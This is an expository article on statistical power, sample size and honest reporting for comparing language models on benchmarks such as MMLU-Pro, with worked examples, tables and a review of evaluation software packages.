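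Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, apply the betting idea to repeated runs of the same benchmark. With ten models on GSM8K, they certified 41 of the 45 pairs after only two complete runs. Yang and Chen, by contrast, found 391 of 394 gaps unsupported, but ten models are easier to separate than hundreds, and the question here is narrower. The method compares what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, performance on exactly those problems, so item noise does not affect the comparison.

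### The verdicts side by side

Kotawala applied the different procedures to the same leaderboards. The table adds a row for all 45 MMLU-Pro pairs.

| Procedure | Unresolved, Open LLM Leaderboard (40 pairs) | Unresolved, MMLU-Pro neighbours (9 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| One planned test per pair | 11 | 4 |
| Bonferroni correction for the pairs shown | 14 | 4 |
| Bonferroni correction for all 45 MMLU-Pro pairs | – | 5 |
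| Looks at any time | 14 | 5 |
| Items clustered by subject | – | 6 |

The extra row matters because a reader of a ten-model table can compare any two models, not only neighbours. Kotawala is right that his four verdicts stand when the correction covers all 45 pairs, but a fifth pair then gets the same verdict. The models at ranks 5 and 6 have an N* of 5,787, which the correction multiplies by 2.14 to about 12,400, more than the 12,032 items available.

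The same pair's lead is still significant when looks are allowed at any time. The models split their discordant items 1,680 to 1,454, which gives a capital of about 80 in Kotawala's version of the betting test, well above the 20 it requires. Kotawala writes that the data fail to cross this stricter threshold, but that seems to be a slip. The pair becomes unresolved only in the sense that, with continuous monitoring, a new test of the same size would have slightly less than 80% power to detect such a gap.

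Clustering changes the most verdicts. With each N* multiplied by its design effect for subjects, six of the nine gaps were unresolved. To test the stability of this count, Kotawala redrew the 14 subjects at random 1,000 times. Five gaps were unresolved in 45% of the draws and six in 55%. The count also depends on how the clusters are defined. It was five when he split each subject in half and nine when he grouped the items by difficulty. The count of nine deserves little weight, because he measured difficulty by the same ten models' answers, and benchmark builders don't sample whole groups of equally hard questions.

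Only the gaps between ranks 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 7 and 8 remain resolved under every procedure in the table. These gaps are small, 0.9 to 1.7 points, but they can be resolved because the models in each pair give nearly the same answers, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.93.

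## How to report a power analysis

Four, five or six gaps among the MMLU-Pro leaders were unresolved, depending on the correction and on how Kotawala treated the subjects. Readers can judge such a result only if the analyst states these choices, and most analysts state very little. Arawjo cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics.

### Before the run

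In *Guidelines for effective sample size determination*, Lenth (2001) plans a blood-pressure trial in a few lines. The trial should have 80% power at the 5% level to detect a treatment mean 15 mm Hg below the control mean. Past experiments with similar subjects and instruments suggest a standard deviation of 20 mm Hg. A sceptical reader can dispute each of these numbers, and a doctor can judge whether a difference of 15 mm Hg matters.

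Other plans use standardised effects, which are harder to dispute. *VERITAS* (2026), a system of AI agents that tests hypotheses on medical images, computes the power of its regressions for an effect that is "medium" by Jacob Cohen's convention, regardless of what the regression is about. A reader commenting on *80 power lie* (2017), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, objects that a meaningful calculation starts from practical significance in the units of measurement. The reader adds that the standard deviation is also an estimate, so the resulting power is uncertain.

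When the scores are accuracies, the gap is measured in percentage points, and the reason for choosing it should come from how the models will be used. For example, a company might decide that three fewer wrong answers per hundred would just cover the cost of switching models. The rest of the plan for comparing models A and B is a two-sided test at the 5% level, 80% power, the usual paired interval, 13% discordant items, and n counted in independent questions. This plan requires 1,126 items. Each row of the table changes one of these choices.

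| Change to the plan | Items for 80% power |
|---|---|
| none | 1,126 |
| smallest gap that matters is 2 points | 2,540 |
| one-sided test | 890 |
| 90% power | 1,510 |
| 20% discordant items | 1,740 |
| questions in groups of five, ICC of 0.1 | 1,580 |

A reader can learn almost nothing from the statement "1,126 items give 80% power" alone. A plan should also give the power at several gaps and numbers of items, because the true gap may differ from the planned one.

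The share of discordant items is usually the least certain input. Miller suggests estimating the variances from earlier evaluation data. A pilot of 100 questions would estimate a 13% share with a standard error of 3.4 points, so the true share might well be 20%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems that write software, advises adding a margin for this uncertainty. When Kotawala raised and lowered the correlation between each pair of models by 0.10, the number of unresolved pairs ranged from 9 to 12 of 40 on the Open LLM Leaderboard and from 2 to 4 of 9 on MMLU-Pro. With the same changes in the running example, the required sample ranges from about 830 to 1,420 items.

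Even n can be ambiguous, because it can mean the total sample size or the number per condition. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional narratives change language models' approval decisions. It gives the minimum detectable effect for all 14,618 decisions as 2.2 points in the text and 1.6 in a figure caption. Its formula yields 2.2 if the 14,618 decisions are split equally between the two conditions, and 1.6 if each condition has 14,618.

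A study with many tests can report its power analysis in a table. *On the Relation between Code Quality and Machine Learning Performance* (2026) lists the test, sample size, power and minimum detectable effect of every analysis, and whether an effect that small would matter. With 265,363 observations, the minimum detectable correlation is 0.0082, which the paper rightly labels negligible. That value fits a one-sided test, while the 0.021 listed for 45,443 observations fits a two-sided test, and the table has no column showing which kind was used.

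A report of simulated power should also give the process that generated the data, the number of simulated test sets, the simulation error and the rejection rate at a gap of zero. Without the generating process, readers can't explain discrepancies between the simulated power and the formula's. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026), a study of whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers, simulated power from a pilot of 100 items. For GLM-5.3, the pilot gap was 8.8 points, and the simulation gave 25% power with 100 items and 80% with about 400. But the pilot's interval, −1.5 to 19.1, implies a standard error of 5.3 points, from which the formula gives 39% power with 100 items and 80% with about 280. Either the simulated data varied more than the real data, or the simulation used a stricter test.

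### After the run

Miller proposes a table with the number of questions, the number of clusters, the difference with its standard error, the 95% interval and the correlation between the two models' scores. For the running example, and for the version in which the questions come from 200 passages, it looks like this:

| Comparison | Questions | Clusters | Difference (standard error) | 95% interval | Correlation |
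|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B, independent questions | 1,000 | 1,000 | +3.0 (1.14) | 0.8 to 5.2 | 0.62 |
| A minus B, five questions per passage | 1,000 | 200 | +3.0 (1.34) | 0.4 to 5.6 | 0.62 |

Readers can calculate the minimum detectable effect by multiplying the standard error by 2.80. In the first row, multiplying the standard error by √1,000 gives σ_D, which the next team needs for its own plan.

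In Miller's fictional example, the model Dreadnought beats Galleon on two of three benchmarks, so a reader who saw only the scores would choose Dreadnought. With confidence intervals added, the only significant difference is Galleon's 2.5-point lead on the third benchmark, a mathematics test.

### Power at the observed gap

After a non-significant result, some analysts compute the power of their test at the gap they observed. If this "observed power" is high, they take the result as good evidence that there is no difference. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) lists articles in 19 applied journals that recommended power calculations after the experiment, and notes that programs such as SPSS print observed power.

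The calculation adds nothing to the p-value. In the power formula, μ is the true gap divided by the standard error. Putting the observed gap in its place turns μ into z, the test statistic:

observed power = Φ(z − 1.96) + Φ(−z − 1.96)

The p-value also depends only on z, so each p-value has exactly one observed power:

| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91% |
| 0.005 | 80% |
| 0.008 (models A and B) | 75% |
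| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.20 (the Winogrande pair) | 25% |
| 0.50 | 10% |

When p is 0.05, z is 1.96 and the first term is Φ(0), or one half. A non-significant result from this test therefore always has observed power below about 50%, so it cannot be "not significant despite high observed power".

Using observed power this way also ranks evidence backwards. Suppose two benchmarks each show a 1-point lead, with standard errors of 1.0 and 0.6 points. Neither lead is significant, and the observed powers are 17% and 39%. The second benchmark gives stronger evidence of a difference, because its p-value is 0.10, against 0.32 for the first. But an advocate of observed power would take it as the stronger evidence of no difference, because its observed power is higher. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox.

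They find the same flaw in treating the minimum detectable effect as an upper bound on the true effect. In their example, an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1.0255 has a 95% interval from −0.01 to 4.01. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a true value of 4, but the interval still includes 4. The Winogrande pair has a minimum detectable effect of 3.0 points, but its interval extends to 3.4.

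The objection doesn't cover every power calculation an analyst makes after collecting data. VERITAS, for instance, recomputes power from the sample sizes it obtained, but at an effect fixed beforehand, so the figure describes the design and does not depend on the result. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) questions the habit of treating planned power as always desirable and later calculations as suspect.

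In principle, a power calculation based on the observed gap can be used to plan the next study, but not to describe the study the gap came from (University of Texas, *Common Misteaks*). The observed gap is still only a rough guide. A gap of 0.8 points, the lower end of model A's interval, would require about 17,000 items, while a gap of 5.2 points, the upper end, would require about 370.

### Does the resolution ratio escape the objection?

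Kotawala's main diagnostic is the ratio of the number of items to the required sample size at the observed gap, q = N / N*. A gap is resolved if q is at least 1. Substituting the formula for N* gives

q = N × gap² / (2.80² × σ_D²) = z² / 2.80²

so q reaches 1 when z is 2.80, which is when p is 0.005 and observed power is 80%. For a single pair, calling a gap "resolved" is the same as calling it significant at the 0.5% level. Kotawala concedes that q carries no information beyond the p-value there.

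He gives two defences. The first is that he uses q only to show how large a benchmark would have to be to detect gaps of the displayed size, not to argue that a ranking is true or false. The second is that q combines easily with corrections for many pairs and for clusters, which multiply N*. The first defence is fair, but noise in the observed gap carries over to the required size. The second is mostly about convenience, because the analyst could apply the same corrections to the test itself.

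Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) points out that the original criticism was about the power of a single test. Over a whole leaderboard, the share of gaps with q below 1 is informative, though it is still the share of p-values above 0.005.

Kotawala also describes a version that avoids the problem by having the analyst fix the target gap in advance. For a 2-point target, q in the running example is 1,000 / 2,540, or 0.39. Only the variance estimate comes from the scores, so a lucky lead can't make the benchmark look adequate.

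### When the interval contains zero

For the Winogrande pair, an analyst can report the range of gaps consistent with the data, from a 0.7-point lead for Llama-3-8B to a 3.4-point lead for gemma-7b. To claim that the two models are practically equal, the analyst needs an equivalence test.

The analyst first fixes an equivalence margin, say 2 points, and takes as the null hypothesis that the true gap is at least 2 points in either direction. Schuirmann's 1987 method, as Hoenig and Heisey describe it, rejects this hypothesis if the whole 90% interval lies between −2 and 2. The interval is 90% because the method runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each margin. A true gap of 2 points or more lies beyond only one margin, so the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most 5%.

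The 90% interval for the Winogrande pair runs from −0.4 to 3.1 points. It includes zero and extends beyond the margins, so the test set can show neither that the two models differ nor that they are practically equal. On MMLU-Pro, the third- and fourth-place models are 0.1 points apart, and their scores have a correlation of 0.99. Kotawala's figures imply a standard error of about 0.06 points and a 90% interval from about 0 to 0.2. He counts this pair as unresolved, but it passes an equivalence test with any sensible margin.

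Showing equality takes many items. If the true gap is zero, σ_D² is 0.13 in the running example, and the 90% interval fits inside the margins when the observed gap is within 2 − 1.645 standard errors' worth of points of zero. For 80% power, the observed gap may fall outside that range 10% of the time on each side, which adds a multiplier of 1.282:

N = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.13 / 0.02² ≈ 2,784 items

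With 1,000 items, the test has only 9% power even if the models are exactly equal. If the true gap is 1 point, halfway to the margin, the test needs about 8,030 items to reach 80% power.

Some analysts declare two models equal when the difference is not significant and the power at the margin was high. This rule gets harder to satisfy as the data improve. For example, with 10,000 items, an observed gap of 0.5 points is not significant and the power at a 2-point margin is nearly 100%, so the models count as equal. With 40,000 items, the same gap is significant, so they no longer count as equal, although the 90% interval is now 0.2 to 0.8, well inside the margins.

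*The Paradox of Robustness* set a band of ±3 points for practical equality and found an overall effect of 0.3 points. If the 14,618 decisions were independent and evenly split, the 90% interval would be about −1.0 to 1.6 points. That is inside the band, so the claim of no practical effect would hold. But the decisions include 20 repeats of each condition, so the interval is too narrow if the effect varies between conditions.

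### Why significant gaps from small test sets are too large

In 2014 Andrew Gelman and John Carlin named the exaggeration that low power causes in significant results the Type M (magnitude) error, and called a significant result in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. In the running example, with 1,000 items, the power formula's normal distribution gives these averages:

| True gap | Power | Average size of a significant gap | Exaggeration |
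|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 14% | 2.8 points | 2.8 times |
| 2 points | 42% | 3.1 points | 1.5 times |
| 3 points | 75% | 3.5 points | 1.16 times |
| 5 points | 99% | 5.0 points | none |

Even at the conventional 80% power, statistically significant gaps overestimate the true gap by about 12% on average. Publishing only significant results can also make confidence intervals less reliable. If the true gap is 1 point, for example, only 81% of the published 95% intervals contain it.

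The chain-of-thought study may have overestimated a gap because its run was small. For the model deepseek-v4-flash, the pilot gap was 3.8 points, and the projected sample size for 80% power was about 1,800 items. A run of 300 items gave a gap of 6.0 points with p = 0.046. These two numbers imply a standard error of 3.0, so no gap below 5.9 points could have been significant in that run. If the true gap is 3.8 points, significant runs of this size would show 7.7 points on average. The pilot may equally have underestimated the gap, but the next study should still plan for a gap below 6 points.

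Analysts can limit the damage by reporting every comparison they ran and remeasuring the winner's lead on fresh items. Labeling a result a "directional finding" doesn't help. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models that stand in for survey respondents, reports a minimum detectable effect of 0.28 standard deviations with 100 paired scores, or 0.48 after correction for all pairs of 37 models. It calls an effect of 0.12 underpowered and suggests treating it as directional. If that effect comes from 100 pairs, its 95% interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.32, so even its direction is uncertain.

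### A model report

Suppose the company from the running example needs a lead of at least 2 points to justify switching to model A. Its report could read:

> Model A will replace model B only if it is at least 2 points more accurate, because a smaller lead would not prevent enough errors to justify the change. Both models answered the same 1,000 questions once each, and the questions share no passages or templates. The plan, written before the run, was to reject "no difference" if the two-sided 95% interval for the mean paired difference (normal approximation) excluded zero. In earlier comparisons, similar models disagreed on about 13% of such questions. At that rate, the test has 14% power for a true difference of 1 point, 42% for 2 points, 75% for 3 and 99% for 5. Model A scored 80.0% and model B 77.0%, a difference of 3.0 points (standard error 1.14, 95% interval 0.8 to 5.2, p = 0.008).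 Only A was right on 80 questions, and only B on 50. Model A is more accurate than model B on questions of this kind, but its lead may be smaller than 2 points. This was the only comparison, and the analyst looked at the results once.

The first paragraph shows a weakness in the design, which had 42% power at the gap the company cares about and would have needed about 2,540 questions to reach 80%.

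### Checklists and official guidance

Conferences ask for less than this. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires a checklist with each paper. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, quotes the 2021 version, which asked whether authors had reported error bars, for example over random seeds, and the 2023 version, which added "other information about the statistical significance". Both versions concern the analysis of finished experiments. Recht thinks the first question was reasonable and calls the later additions "statistics creep". Authors may also answer no, and according to *paper information checklist*, a copy of the guidance, they can justify this by saying that error bars would be too expensive to compute. The template for NeurIPS (2026) leaves the checklist and technical appendices out of the nine-page limit, so lack of space does not justify an omission.

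Government bodies have gone further, but only with voluntary guidance. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, published draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, which it describes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. In separate guidance on evaluation statistics, NIST asks evaluators to disclose the statistical model they assume and to say which kind of accuracy they are estimating. It also recommends mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty together with each system's ability. These often give narrower intervals but require more assumptions.

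The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026) as a guide for outside evaluators. The guide advises them to choose the number of items by power analysis "where possible", report standard errors or intervals, and agree on the research approach before collecting data. It does not cover how to interpret results, so it gives no advice on what to conclude from an interval that contains zero.

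It also recommends that evaluators typically use 70 to 80% of the items for tuning prompts and keep 20 to 30% for the reported result, to avoid tuning on the final test questions. On a 1,000-item benchmark, this leaves 200 to 300 items and lowers the power to detect a 3-point gap from 75% to between 22% and 30%. According to a footnote, the percentages are a rule of thumb and absolute size matters more. Keeping the sets separate is right, but evaluators should compute the power for the items that remain after the split.

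### What the software computes

Four open-source Python packages cover different parts of the work, including sk-power and llm-power. *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) introduced sk-power, which simulates an evaluation, estimates its minimum detectable effect and assesses reported gains. Kotawala's llm-power computes the required sample size, the minimum detectable effect and q from the paired variance.

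The evalci library by Chandrahas does both planning and analysis, but its closed-form power function treats the models as if they answered separate questions. For models A and B, the function should return roughly 2,900 items instead of 1,126. A simulation option lets the user correlate the models' answers, but Chandrahas calls the correlation setting a simplification and the results indicative.

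For the analysis, evalci prints a one-line report with the difference, the 95% interval, the p-value and n. The interval comes from a bootstrap and the p-value from a separate test, so the two can disagree near the threshold, as they did for the HellaSwag pair. If the user chooses McNemar's test, evalci applies the exact or the continuity-corrected form, both conservative. For A and B, the corrected form gives p = 0.011 instead of 0.009. The line omits the number of clusters, the correlation and the smallest gap that matters, so the author has to add them.

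Arawjo's evalstats analyzes scores that already exist, so the user has to decide on the size of the test set beforehand, with a tool such as llm-power or sk-power. evalstats chooses the interval and the test automatically, using the Bonett–Price interval and the mid-p test for right-or-wrong scores. It widens the intervals when there are several comparisons and does not compute statistics on fewer than 15 items.
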